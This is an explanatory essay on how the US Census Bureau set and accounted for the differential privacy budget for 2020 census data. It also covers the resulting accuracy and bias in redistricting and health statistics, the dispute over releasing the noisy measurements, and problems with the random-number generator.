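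In April 2021 the budget rose to 12.2. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) explains that the Bureau had deliberately tuned the earlier releases to favor privacy, and that the new value came from more than 600 trial runs aimed at producing accurate redistricting data. Two months later the committee raised the budget again.

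| Date | Purpose | ε for people | ε for housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Rehearsal in Providence | – | – | 0.25 |
| October 2019 | Demonstration data | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| May, September and November 2020 | Demonstration data | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | Demonstration data | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| June 2021 | Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau's records disagree on one entry, the October 2019 housing budget. The 2021 newsletter gives 0.5 for housing in all four early releases, but the memorandum that set the October budget gives 2.0. The Bureau also switched from pure differential privacy to zCDP in September 2020. From then on each ε is converted from ρ, so the 4.5 for May and the 4.5 for September do not describe the same protection.

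When the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final value, it said that users had asked after April for better figures for tribal areas, towns and census tracts, more accurate race and ethnicity statistics at many levels, and more accurate occupancy rates. They also complained of bias, because errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and homogeneous ones. The Bureau met some of these requests by changing the algorithm and the rest with a larger budget, most of which went to total population and to race by ethnicity for block groups and larger areas. It rejected a request for nearly perfect block counts, saying that they would make effective privacy protection impossible.

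Users did not see demonstration data at the final setting before the Bureau used that setting. The committee chose the setting on 8 June. After users asked for some way to judge the decision, the Census Bureau issued *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021) on 1 July, with error measures and charts. The Bureau planned to publish the matching demonstration tables in September, a month after the redistricting data.

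### Who should choose, and by what rule?

The mathematics does not determine the value of ε. In their 2018 paper on privacy and accuracy as social choices, Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte treat the choice as a matter of dividing a scarce resource. An agency can use the same confidential data to provide more accuracy or more privacy, and the best available algorithm determines how much of one it must give up to gain more of the other. The agency should choose the point where a little more accuracy is worth as much to society as the privacy lost to get it. No market can find that point, because everyone gets the same tables and the same protection regardless of what they would have paid. Somebody has to choose on the public's behalf, and Abowd and Schmutte concede that this requires a better understanding of how much people value accuracy and privacy.

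The committee stated a different rule, which was to find the lowest ε that meets users' legitimate needs. This rule puts those needs ahead of privacy, so ε rises whenever the list of needs grows, which is roughly what happened. The Bureau asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to review the system, and JASON's *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022) describes the increases as a natural result of responding to complaints about the data. JASON praised the Bureau for making the process so open, but found that it had not measured concrete disclosure risks well enough for them to play a part in the decision. Demographers could download the demonstration tables and count the errors in a county, but no comparable public data showed how much easier an attack had become.

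The gain from the last increase can be estimated for one important use, enforcing the Voting Rights Act. For this, the Justice Department needs to know the size of the largest racial or ethnic group in a small area. JASON cites tests by Wright and Irimata, who checked how often that group's share of a block group's population stayed within five percentage points of the published 2010 figure. It did so at least 95 per cent of the time in block groups of 550 people or more with the April settings, and in those of 450 or more with the June settings. Only 2,614 of the 199,698 block groups in the study had between 450 and 549 residents, and among those the success rate rose by about two percentage points. By this test, the redistricting data were already nearly good enough in April. The better argument for the June increase concerns the towns, tracts and tribal areas that users had complained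 about.

The loss of privacy from the increase is harder to determine. JASON measured it using the ceiling on an attacker's success described earlier, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. At ε = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.013, barely above guessing. At 19.61 it is 0.999999997, and JASON concluded that the formal guarantee at this level provides "little guaranteed uncertainty". The ceiling was already 0.998 at the October 2019 budget of 6.0, so by this measure the guarantee offered almost no protection even before anyone outside the Bureau complained about accuracy.

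Experiments suggest that the protection is stronger than the guarantee alone implies. JASON reports that when the Bureau repeated its reidentification attack on data protected at ε = 16, it correctly identified 8.2 per cent of people, down from 17 per cent without noise. Many of the remaining hits probably came from guessing that people belonged to the majority group, and for the most exposed people, the attack on data from the 2020 system did hardly better than a random draw. To some extent, the attack was too weak to exploit what the guarantee permits, and the published ε also overstates how much the noisy data reveal. The size of that overstatement can be calculated.

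### How the Bureau arrived at 19.61

The Bureau did its accounting in ρ and used ε only when it reported the result. Terada and colleagues traced the conversion through the Bureau's documents and code. With the code, the Bureau published two "certificates of disclosure avoidance" that give the exact budgets as fractions. The budget is 293,764/114,921 (2.5562) for people and 11,417,641/152,349,649 (0.0749) for housing, for a total of 2.6312.

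At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the first converts to an ε of 17.14 and the second to 2.47. In its press release, the Bureau added these two rounded values to get 19.61, the total that became famous. (Without the rounding, the sum would have been 19.62.) Adding the ρ values first and converting the total gives a smaller ε of 17.44 for the same noise, and the Bureau's budget document lists that figure as the overall ε.

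The simplest conversion formula, due to Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, shows why the order matters:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

Because the conversion from ρ to ε includes a square root, a small amount of ρ adds far more to ε when converted separately than when added to a larger budget. Housing accounts for about 3 per cent of the total ρ. It adds 2.47 to ε if converted separately, but 0.29 if converted together with the population budget. Both totals are valid, since any procedure that satisfies the definition at 17.44 also satisfies it at 19.61, but the larger total states a weaker guarantee than necessary.

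A careful outsider would have had trouble reproducing either total, because the Bureau's paper and code don't match. The paper names a Bun–Steinke conversion, but there are two, and they convert the combined ρ to ε values of 18.20 and 17.73. The code uses a tighter formula by Clément Canonne, Gautam Kamath and Steinke, which is the only one of the three that gives 17.44. The choice of δ matters even more. With δ = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, the simpler Bun–Steinke formula gives an ε of about 14.7 instead of 18.2 for the same noisy counts. An agency could therefore report a smaller ε by picking a larger δ, without changing the data it releases.

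### What the noise lets an attacker do

Suppose again that an attacker knows every record except Jessie's and has to decide between two versions of it, D₁ and D₂. The attacker can combine all the noisy counts that depend on the record into a single score. With Gaussian noise, the score follows a standard bell curve if D₁ is true, and the curve shifts right by √(2ρ) if D₂ is true. For the redistricting data, that shift is 2.29 standard deviations. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent, the attacker should choose D₂ only when the score exceeds 2.33. The average score when D₂ is true is 2.29, just below that threshold, so the attacker correctly chooses D₂ slightly less than half the time.

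This calculation treats the Bureau's whole-number noise as if it were continuous. Terada and colleagues checked it against a simulation by Kifer and colleagues, who drew a million samples under each version of the record using the actual budget allocation. The two results agree to two decimal places, but neither is a proof. The ceiling that can be proved for any procedure with ρ = 2.63 is somewhat higher, at 0.698 for a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

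To make such ceilings comparable with ordinary privacy budgets, Terada and colleagues find the smallest pure ε that would give the same ceiling at the same false positive rate. They call this value the operationally equivalent ε.

| False positive rate | Proven ceiling on success | Equivalent pure ε | Estimated best success | Equivalent pure ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.698 | 4.25 | 0.487 | 3.89 |
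| 5% | 0.947 | 2.94 | 0.742 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 0.962 | 3.18 | 0.844 | 2.13 |

Pure differential privacy caps the success rate at e^ε times the false positive rate. In the first row, the success rate of 0.698 is 69.8 times the false positive rate of 0.01, so ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 69.8, which is 4.25. The proven values dip and then rise because pure differential privacy also sets a bound on missed detections, and that bound is the stricter one when the false positive rate is 10 per cent.

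The pair (19.61, 10⁻¹⁰) shows none of this. For ρ = 2.63, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.63 and a standard deviation of 2.29. In a typical release, the evidence makes the true version of Jessie's record about 14 times as likely as the false one. To quote an ε with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, the Bureau had to use a point far out in the tail. A loss of 17.44 is about six and a half standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one release in ten billion would reach it. The pair describes only that extreme. It would also hold for a procedure with a privacy loss of 17.44 in every release, which an attacker would almost always defeat. Terada and colleagues calculate that even with the better total of 17.44, the ceiling implied by the pair is within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 at all three false positive rates.

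JASON warned in its report that its figures are not tight for zCDP and that the real system does better. It searched the (ε, δ) pairs that ρ = 2.63 implies for the lowest ceiling, but got down only to 0.997. The search could not do much better because each pair discards most of the curve. Terada and colleagues reach 0.698 by applying the zCDP condition directly to the attacker's yes-or-no decision. JASON also took 19.61 to be the conversion of ρ = 2.63, an easy mistake because the Bureau's announcement did not mention ρ.

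The same bell-curve calculation can be run backwards for the earlier zCDP releases, using JASON's information that the Bureau converted them at the same δ. The results are approximate, but they tell a different story about the budget's history from the one in the published numbers. Both columns assume a false positive rate of 1 per cent:

| Release | Published ε | Ceiling implied by that ε | Attacker's estimated success |
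|---|---|---|---|
| September and November 2020 | 4.5 | 0.900 | 0.04 |
| April 2021 | 12.2 | above 0.9999 | 0.20 |
| June 2021 | 19.61 | 0.999999997 | 0.49 |

Judged by the published ε, the guarantee was already nearly empty in 2020 and the later increases hardly mattered, but judged by the noise, it was strong in 2020 and the final increase more than doubled the success of a near-omniscient attacker. The Bureau called 19.61 "exponentially higher" than 12.2, which is true of e^ε. Measured in ρ, the person budget rose about two and a half times, enough to shrink the noise by a little over a third if the shares had stayed the same. That is a substantial loss of privacy, but far smaller than the thousandfold change in e^ε. A member of the public objecting to the June decision would have had a better argument using ρ than ε.

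The equivalent values should not become the new headline numbers, though. An equivalent ε of 4.25 holds only at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the system does not satisfy pure differential privacy at 4.25 or any other finite value. Someone searching the whole country for people with a rare trait would find a 1 per cent rate unworkable, because it would produce more than three million false alarms. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the bell-curve calculation gives an equivalent ε of about 8.8, more than double the value at 1 per cent. Yet the attacker would find only 0.7 per cent of the real cases, and this success rate is easier to understand than any ε and harder to misuse.

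Terada and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge the adequacy of the census protection mainly by the size of 19.61. They are right, but their results do not show that the protection is strong. An attacker who knows everyone else's record and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate still detects the alternative version of Jessie's record about three times in four. Real people were protected partly by the noise and partly by the fact that nobody knows that much about their neighbours.

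### Noise the Bureau did not need

The proven 0.698 is higher than the estimated 0.487 because ρ summarises the noise without fully describing it. If the Bureau calculated the privacy loss exactly, it could either show that its guarantee was stronger than the one it published or meet the published guarantee with less noise. Bureau researchers had asked whether a tighter analysis was possible. In *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think*, Su, Su and Wang (2024) found that it was, with between 8.50 and 13.76 per cent of the budget unused at each of eight geographic levels.

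That calculation made two simplifications. It treated neighbouring databases as differing by an added or removed record, whereas the Bureau defines them as differing by a changed record, and it assumed the same amount of noise in every count. Even so, it took about 1,000 hours of processor time for a single way of dividing the budget. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026), removed both simplifications. It studied the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, the second major release from the 2020 census, which adds detail on age, sex, families and households.

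In that file, each person contributes to 80 noisy counts, from ten sets of questions at each of eight levels. Changing a record can move a person to a block on the far side of the country, so up to 160 counts change. The exact privacy loss depends on how the whole-number noise in all 160 adds up. The sum of two continuous Gaussian variables is Gaussian, but sums of the Bureau's discrete noise deviate from a Gaussian curve, which matters when the answer has to be right to 35 decimal places. Su and colleagues rewrote the sum as an integral and evaluated it at a grid of points. They then found a way to prove that nearly all the points contribute nothing, which in one case left 203 out of more than a million. The calculation now takes half an hour, so they could run it for all 946 combinations of budget allocations in the file.

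They conclude that the Bureau could have given the same guarantee with 15.08 to 24.82 per cent less noise variance, which would make the typical error from noise about 8 to 13 per cent smaller. By Abowd and Schmutte's reasoning, the Bureau was therefore operating inside the frontier, where accuracy can improve without any loss of privacy. The benefit to users is less certain, because these figures describe the noise before post-processing. Wright and Irimata believed that post-processing contributed more to the errors in the published tables than the noise did. If they were right, those errors would shrink by less than 8 to 13 per cent.

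### Is ε the right thing to argue about?

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, thinks people worry too much about the value of ε. Cyffers argues that a privacy budget is hard to interpret because privacy risk itself is hard to estimate, and that every rival method has the same difficulty, but less visibly. On this view, saying that nobody knows how to set ε drives organisations towards methods with no guarantee. The census after the 2026 ban is an uncomfortable example of this shift.

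Cyffers also shows that a large ε can be compatible with modest leakage. If a survey asks a yes-or-no question and a randomised procedure reports the true answer 75 per cent of the time, ε is 1.1. If the survey instead asks people to name their favourite among 3,790 emoji, reporting the truth 75 per cent of the time gives an ε of about 9.3. The procedure reveals the true answer equally often in both cases, but ε is larger for the emoji question because any particular wrong answer is much less likely.

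The main recommendation is to check the order of magnitude of ε and then focus on what the guarantee covers. Apple's first deployment of differential privacy advertised a budget of 1 but, as Cyffers recounts, permitted 16 for each day of use, so a few days were enough to exhaust any meaningful protection. Debating whether 1 was the right value would not have uncovered this. In the census too, it matters more to Jessie whether the guarantee's unit is a person or a family, and which figures the Bureau published without noise, than whether ε is 17.44 or 19.61.

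The census is evidence against one of Cyffers's recommendations, which is to do the accounting with more precise tools and then convert the result to (ε, δ) for publication, on the grounds that a slightly loose conversion does little harm. For the redistricting data, the conversion raised the upper limit on an attacker's success from 0.698 to almost exactly 1. Critics could then cite a number that appeared to prove the protection was a sham, and defenders had to explain why a theorem they had praised for its precision should not be read literally. The Bureau could have avoided much of this by publishing ρ in the same press release, along with two or three upper limits on an attacker's success.

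The reassessments are also limited in scope. Terada and colleagues analyse only the stage that adds noise, so their ceilings leave out the invariants, including Jessie's state of residence. They cover only the redistricting data, while Su and colleagues cover only the second file. Nobody has yet applied the exact method to the redistricting data.

An attacker can use every file at once. JASON pointed out that the Bureau called the redistricting budget "global" even though more releases from the same records were coming, and had set no limit for all of them together. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2022) reports that the March 2022 demonstration data for the second file used an ε of 20.82 for people and 22.77 for housing. The committee then chose final settings for that file separately, and the Bureau scheduled its release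 for May 2023. Su and colleagues give its budget as ρ = 4.96, or an ε of 26.34, nearly twice the ρ of the redistricting data. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the bell-curve calculation for this file alone puts the attacker's success at about 0.8, above the 0.698 that Terada and colleagues proved for the redistricting file.

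## How much accuracy was lost, and what caused the loss?

The privacy loss depends only on the noise, but mapmakers and demographers use the tables after post-processing, which adds further error. The combined error varies greatly with the size of the place. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, put the error in total population at about 25 per cent for urban census blocks and 0.31 per cent for counties with fewer than 1,000 people.

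Outsiders cannot compare the 2020 tables with the confidential 2020 file. Most studies therefore compare the demonstration data with the tables the Bureau published in 2010. The Bureau kept changing the system until June 2021, so a finding from earlier demonstration data may not hold for the version that produced the 2020 tables.

### Why a floor at zero makes empty places look inhabited

The bias in the counts comes from post-processing. The noise itself has a known spread and a mean of zero, so it does not make counts too high or too low on average. Suppose a county consists of a town of 100 people and four empty blocks, and the system has already fixed the county's total at 100. For simplicity, suppose also that the noise leaves the town's count unchanged and adds either 2 or −2 to each empty block with equal probability. If two blocks get 2 and two get −2, the five counts are 100, 2,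 2, −2 and −2. These add up to 100, so they would need no adjustment if negative counts were allowed. The Bureau's tables cannot contain negative counts, and the closest non-negative numbers with the right total are 98.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0 and 0, which moves 1.33 people from the town to empty blocks.

The town loses people in 15 of the 16 equally likely patterns of noise and gains in none, for an average loss of 1.2. If negative counts were acceptable, its average change would be zero.

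Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto (2020) prove in *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* that, for any symmetric noise, a correction that only makes counts add up introduces no bias, but a floor at zero does. Symmetric noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count by a given amount. Making the counts add up preserves this symmetry, so the errors still cancel on average. A floor at zero breaks the symmetry because it limits only the errors that lower a count. The paper also shows that the floor has no effect when the noise is small compared with the smallest true count, so the bias mainly affects tables with many zeros and small numbers.

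For a census block without a prison, dormitory or other group quarters, the table has one cell for each of 252 combinations of race, ethnicity and voting age, and nearly all of these cells are empty. At the final settings, each cell received noise with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the system replaced negative results with zero, an empty cell would average 3.2/√(2π), or about 1.3 people. Over 252 cells, that would add roughly 320 imaginary people to a block that may have a few dozen real ones. The optimisation has to remove nearly all of them to match the totals for larger areas, and it can subtract only from cells that are still positive.

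Other ways of adding noise can cause the same bias. Abowd points to the 2021 census of England and Wales, where the Office for National Statistics added noise without using differential privacy and then removed negative values. Its small counts came out slightly too high and its large ones slightly too low.

### What happened to electoral districts

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) made the most forceful criticism in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*. They used two sets of demonstration data from April 2021, with ε values of 4.5 and 12.2. Their software combined precincts, the small areas in which officials organise voting, into thousands of realistic district maps that met a population limit according to one version of the data. They then measured the same maps with the other versions.

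At ε = 12.2, precinct populations were off by about 18 people, or 1 per cent, on average. Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people relative to more uniform ones. Because mixed precincts are often next to each other, these errors did not cancel as independent errors largely would over the hundreds of precincts in a congressional district. In Pennsylvania, 10,000 congressional maps kept every district within 0.1 per cent of equal population on the protected data, but 9,915 of them exceeded that limit on the 2010 counts. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise made it impossible to follow the principle of "one person, one vote" as courts interpreted it.

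They sent an early version of the paper to the Bureau, which then raised the budget and changed the post-processing. When data at the final settings appeared in August 2021, they reran most of their tests. The table shows the largest change, in people, to the population of any existing congressional district in four of the states they studied:

| State | ε = 4.5 | ε = 12.2 | ε = 19.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
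| Pennsylvania | 3,996 | 2,164 | 122 |
| Washington | 3,128 | 2,099 | 200 |
| North Carolina | 1,659 | 680 | 319 |
| Alabama | 865 | 483 | 163 |

The last budget increase alone would have shrunk the noise by a little over a third, but Pennsylvania's largest error fell by 94 per cent. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from moving budget between levels and from better post-processing. Kenny and colleagues did not repeat the Pennsylvania map test. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent allows about 700 people per district there, so maps drawn right up to that limit could still exceed it, but probably by much less than before.

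Other findings still held, including the bias against mixed precincts, though it was about half its earlier size. The Bureau had largely removed this bias from areas such as tracts, which have their own noisy counts, but the system does not measure precincts directly. In some simulated districts in Pennsylvania and South Carolina, the protected data still shifted the apparent partisan balance by several percentage points, enough to change whether a map looked like a gerrymander.

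One result got worse at the final settings. In East Ramapo, a school district in New York State, Kenny and colleagues counted the electoral districts in which Black or Hispanic residents formed a majority of registered voters. Among plans with two such districts according to the 2010 data, 58 per cent appeared to have fewer than two at ε = 12.2, and 80 per cent did at the final settings. However, the voter file did not record race, so they inferred it from each voter's surname and the racial make-up of the voter's block. As Cianfarani and Cohen argue, this test mixes the new system's effect on the census counts with its effect on the inference.

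Cianfarani and Cohen also tested the claim of impossibility on a much larger scale, using the final settings. Courts usually accept a state legislative map if its largest and smallest districts differ in population by less than 10 per cent, so each district can be about 5 per cent above or below the average. For each of 93 state legislative chambers, Cianfarani and Cohen drew 100,000 maps that met the 5 per cent limit on the protected data. In half of the chambers, at least 40 per cent of the maps broke that limit when checked against the 2010 counts.

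That sounds like a disaster for mapmakers, but tiny errors can produce it. In the Louisiana senate, the error in a district's population had a standard deviation of only 0.08 per cent. A district has to be very close to the limit already for such an error to push it over. If deviations are spread evenly between −5 and 5 per cent, this happens to about 0.64 per cent of districts. A map fails if any of its 39 districts does, and 1 − 0.9936³⁹ is about 22 per cent. Cianfarani and Cohen observed 23.4 per cent. (Kenny and colleagues, with fewer maps and different software, had found about 5 per cent.)

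Mapmakers can solve this by leaving a small margin. When Cianfarani and Cohen drew maps to a limit of 4.5 per cent instead of 5, none of the 100,000 Louisiana maps broke the 5 per cent limit on the 2010 counts. The same was true for more than half of the chambers, and a limit of 4 per cent worked for 90 per cent of the chambers. This is good evidence against the claim of impossibility, at least for state legislatures. A margin doesn't help with congressional districts, which many states balance to within one person. *Census TopDown* argues that census data was never accurate enough to justify such precision.

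A margin for population doesn't solve every problem with thresholds. To challenge a map under the Voting Rights Act, plaintiffs usually have to show that an additional district could be drawn in which a minority group is a majority of voting-age residents. In 9 per cent of ordinary simulated maps for the Georgia house, the protected data showed a different number of majority-Black districts from the 2010 data, nearly always a larger one. When the software searched for maps with as many such districts as possible, the figure rose to 66 per cent, probably because the search produces many districts just above 50 per cent and favours those that errors have pushed over that threshold. This is the opposite of what happened in East Ramapo, so critics cannot assume that the new system always hides minority districts.

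*Census TopDown* had reached more reassuring conclusions from an early version of the algorithm. The study used reconstructed 2010 records for Texas, with budgets of at most ε = 2 for all levels below the nation. It also tested a standard method for detecting racially polarised voting, which fits a straight line to a minority group's share of each precinct and a candidate's share of the vote there. The noise flattened the line, making voting look less polarised than it was. The effect almost vanished when the researchers left out tiny precincts or weighted each precinct by its number of votes, which analysts should do anyway.

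These budgets were far smaller than the final one, so the test was severe in that respect. But the final algorithm was very different, and nobody knows how closely the reconstructed records resemble the real ones. Cianfarani and Cohen list these two weaknesses, and Cohen worked on both papers.

### Small groups and death rates

In the title of a June 2021 paper, Tom Mueller and Alexis Santos-Lozada made another complaint, that the Bureau's proposed method is biased against rural areas and non-White groups. They wrote before the Bureau released data at the final settings, so their paper cannot show whether the bias remained. In another study based on early data, Mathew Hauer and Santos-Lozada found larger errors in Covid-19 death rates for non-White groups. Li and colleagues note that the study ignored the sign of the errors, so it could not show whether the rates were too high or too low.

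Li and colleagues examined the direction directly, using deaths before the age of 65 in the census tracts of Massachusetts. A death rate is a number of deaths divided by a population, so a population count that is too low makes the rate too high. They simulated 100 sets of deaths with a known gap between Black and White death rates, and then estimated the gap with population counts from three sets of demonstration data:

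| Demonstration data | Error in the estimated gap between Black and White death rates |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | 10% too large |
| May 2020 | 6% too large |
| March 2022 | 2% too large |

The first two rows help separate the effects of noise and post-processing because both versions used the same privacy budget for data about people. In the second version, the Bureau fixed total populations before filling in the detail, and this change alone removed about a third of the bias. The much larger budget for the 2022 data removed most of the remaining bias.

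Li and colleagues found that errors in the counts of Black residents nearly cancelled out when averaged over all tracts. But the earlier versions of the data showed too few Black residents in the typical tract and too many in others, so checking state totals would not have revealed the problem.

When Li and colleagues used real deaths instead of simulated ones, all the versions led to the same conclusions about racial and economic inequality. The study covers only one state and its two largest racial groups, and the March 2022 settings may not be the final ones for that file. They warn that errors could be worse for smaller groups, such as Native Americans.

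### The fight over the noisy measurements

A researcher who knows the distribution of the noise can account for it in an analysis, but only by using the noisy measurements, which are the counts before post-processing. Publishing them would cause no further loss of privacy, because the theorem already covers them. A Bureau researcher raised the possibility at a workshop in December 2019 and said the agency was waiting to hear whether users wanted the measurements.

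On 12 August 2021, the day the redistricting tables came out, 62 researchers wrote to the Bureau's acting director asking for the files. The signers included Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and the political scientist Gary King. Justin Phillips, represented by an election law clinic at Harvard, later requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act and sued after the Bureau refused.

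Abowd defends the refusal on practical grounds. The internal files mixed confidential information with the noisy measurements, and the Bureau had to write new software to extract about 40 terabytes of publishable data from a structure ten times as large. A freedom of information request does not oblige an agency to do that. The parties settled in April 2023, after the Bureau agreed to a firm publication date. In January 2024 the court refused to award Phillips legal fees because it found that the Bureau's plan to publish the files long predated the lawsuit.

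In 2023, the Bureau released noisy measurements for the 2010 demonstration data in April, the 2020 redistricting data in June, and the second 2020 file in October. Researchers waited 22 months for the redistricting measurements, while states used the finished tables to draw new districts.

The 2010 release made a much better accuracy study possible. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, wanted to measure errors against the confidential file, which they could not see. For total population this was easy, because swapping had left the total of every block unchanged and the published 2010 totals were therefore the confidential ones. Counts by race were harder. For each area, they subtracted the noisy count from the published count:

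published count − noisy count = error in the published count − noise.

Subtracting the noisy measurement from the published count cancels the unknown true count, which is part of both. Over thousands of areas, the noise averages nearly zero, leaving the average bias of the published counts.

They found that the noisy measurements are much too rough to replace the tables. The average error in a block's total population was 39.1 people before post-processing and 4.9 after it. Post-processing causes the bias, but it also removes most of the error, because it combines information from different geographic levels and requires counts to be non-negative. The published table is therefore the better source for a single block's figure, but the noisy measurements may be better for estimating a relationship over thousands of blocks, if the statistical model accounts for the noise.

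The bias was small at the final settings. Small blocks, block groups and voting districts gained two or three people on average, and large ones lost about as many, as the theory predicts. This complicates the claim of a bias against rural areas, because sparsely populated places tend to gain people, even though the errors are large relative to their populations. Some of the racial bias reported in the 2021 study remained in block groups and voting districts, where those with 30 to 70 per cent non-White residents lost one to three people on average, but not in tracts.

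However, averages like these can hide errors that recur in the same place. The Bureau had deleted the noisy measurements behind its August 2021 demonstration data and had to run the system again for the 2023 release, which gave Kenny and colleagues two independent runs to compare. If the errors were purely random, they would be uncorrelated between runs. The correlation was close to zero for tracts, but 0.45 for blocks and 0.57 for towns and other places. If each error is the sum of a recurring part and an independent random part, the correlation equals the recurring part's share of the variance, so more than half of the variance for towns came from errors that a new draw of the noise would not change. (Kenny and colleagues report a share of about 40 per cent for voting-age population, but they calculate it by squaring the correlation of 0.63, which appears to understate the share.) An inaccurate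 count for a town may therefore be due more to the town's size and boundaries than to chance.

The noisy files were also hard to use. Abowd says the 2023 article *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, by Cory McCartan, Tyler Simko and Kosuke Imai, called for a central codebook, a guide linking the noisy queries to the published tables, and complete lists of the blocks in each area. He accepts these suggestions but thinks that the Bureau should prioritize research for the 2030 census and that outside researchers should raise money to improve the 2020 files.

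Abowd's larger point is that the format of the tables matters more than access to the noisy files. The redistricting tables show 262 figures for each area, but the system measured far more because it had to produce a list of people. He suggests that the Bureau could use the whole privacy budget on those 262 figures and publish the noisy measurements nearly unchanged. Some would be negative, but the privacy protection would not bias any of them, and each would have a known margin of error. The Bureau has already done something similar for a later 2020 census product on detailed racial and ethnic groups, in which nearly all of the about 500 million figures are noisy measurements.

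The evidence on bias supports Abowd's argument, though publishing unprocessed tables would have drawbacks. More than 90 per cent of the zeros in the 2010 tables are still zeros after the new system's post-processing, whereas an unprocessed table would show people in many empty cells and negative counts in others. State officials had also spent years agreeing on the present format with the Bureau and building software for it. Abowd acknowledges that he was one of the senior officials who decided the system had to produce a list of people. Much of the accuracy loss that critics attributed to differential privacy therefore resulted from the Bureau's decision to keep its tables in their usual format.

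### Compared with the errors the census already had

Every census misses some people, counts others twice and puts some in the wrong place. In internal memos from 2021, Bureau researchers estimated the size of these errors for blocks, and Kenny and colleagues set their own results beside them:

| Source of error | Average error in a block's total population |
|---|---|
| Missed residents and wrongful or double counting | 5.5 people |
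| The 2020 system, after post-processing | 4.9 people |
| Data entry, misplaced housing and similar mistakes | 1.5 people |
| Swapping | none |

They estimate that the new system increases the variance of block totals by about 75 per cent. Without the system, the variance is roughly 5.5² + 1.5² = 32.5, and the system adds 4.9², for a total of 56.5. The calculation is rough because it uses average errors in place of standard deviations.

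Counting errors grow with a block's population, from an average of 0.4 people on blocks with fewer than ten residents to 14.5 on blocks with more than a thousand. The errors from the new system stay roughly constant, so they are small compared with the counting errors on large blocks, but on tiny blocks they are much larger than any other error.

For large areas, errors in the count itself are much larger than those added by differential privacy. Cianfarani and Cohen cite estimates that the 2020 census missed 3.30 per cent of Black residents and 4.99 per cent of Hispanic residents, while it overcounted White residents by 0.66 per cent. At that rate for Black residents, the census would miss about 3,300 people in a congressional district with 100,000 Black residents. The largest error the 2021 redistricting study found in any existing congressional district at the final settings was 319 people.

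Defenders of the new system complained that users blamed it because its errors were visible, while swapping had distorted the data unnoticed for decades. They have a good case for counts by race. Kenny and colleagues estimate that swapping and the new system cause errors of similar size, typically about three people per racial group per block. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to overcount White residents and undercount Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, and the new system had a smaller average bias there. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) supports this with a different method. Its researchers built their own swapping program from Bureau publications, court documents and interviews with staff, and found that the two methods' errors can differ in direction even when they are similar in size.

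Earlier studies that treated the 2010 tables as the truth attributed any difference in the number of Black residents on a block entirely to the new system, although swapping may have caused part of it. The problem is less serious for tracts and larger areas, because the Bureau swapped most households over short distances.

The new system did make total population counts less accurate. Swapping kept the numbers of residents and adults on every block exactly as they were in the confidential file, while the new system changes population totals at every level below the state. Mapmakers who balance districts by population and small towns whose funding depends on a head count lost accuracy they previously had. Larger counting errors don't cancel this loss, because the new errors are added to them.

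Kenny and colleagues knew of no published error figures for the swapping in the 1990, 2000 or 2010 censuses. They asked the Bureau, which has the confidential files and the swapping method, to publish such figures for 2010 alongside those for the new system. The Bureau would have to weigh the privacy risk, because error figures precise enough to be useful for small areas could reveal something about the people there.

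## Did the software do what the proof assumed?

The theorem applies to the published tables only if the program drew noise of the stated kind, used random numbers that nobody could predict, and scaled the noise to the most that one person could change each count. In 2018, Garfinkel and colleagues reported a "profound lack" of tools for checking such programs and compared the field to public-key cryptography in 1989.

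The Bureau relied mainly on openness. It published 62,572 lines of Python code from the 2018 rehearsal and, in January 2020, another 33,853 lines from the prototype that produced the first demonstration data. It also consulted outside reviewers, including an audit team from the company Galois. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy*, by Bureau employees Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020), describes the problems they ran into.

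### Random numbers for the census

The prototype took its random numbers from the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator. Its output looks random but follows a fixed formula, and anyone who sees 624 outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones. Garfinkel and Leclerc sketch how an attacker could have used this to undo the protection. Most cells in the detailed query are empty, so their noisy counts consist only of noise. Each count uses two outputs, so a run of 312 cells known to be empty could reveal the generator's state, and the next cell would confirm it. The attacker could then calculate the noise in every other cell and subtract it. The attacker would first have to work back from each noise value to the random bits behind it, so the attack was not immediately practical. But the Bureau has since published billions of noisy measurements, which are the data such an attack would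 need.

Finding a replacement took several attempts. Reseeding the Twister from the operating system before every draw was too slow. The team then wrongly assumed that Intel's version of Python used the random-number hardware in Intel's chips. For the 2018 rehearsal they used another Intel library, but later testing revealed several flaws in it. Next they planned to take all the random numbers directly from the chips. This would have taken about 12 minutes on a cluster of 20 machines, compared with 8 hours using the operating system's own source. Outside reviewers objected that nobody can audit a generator built into a chip. By late 2020 the team planned to use a generator based on the AES cipher, with starting values that mixed output from the chip and the operating system.

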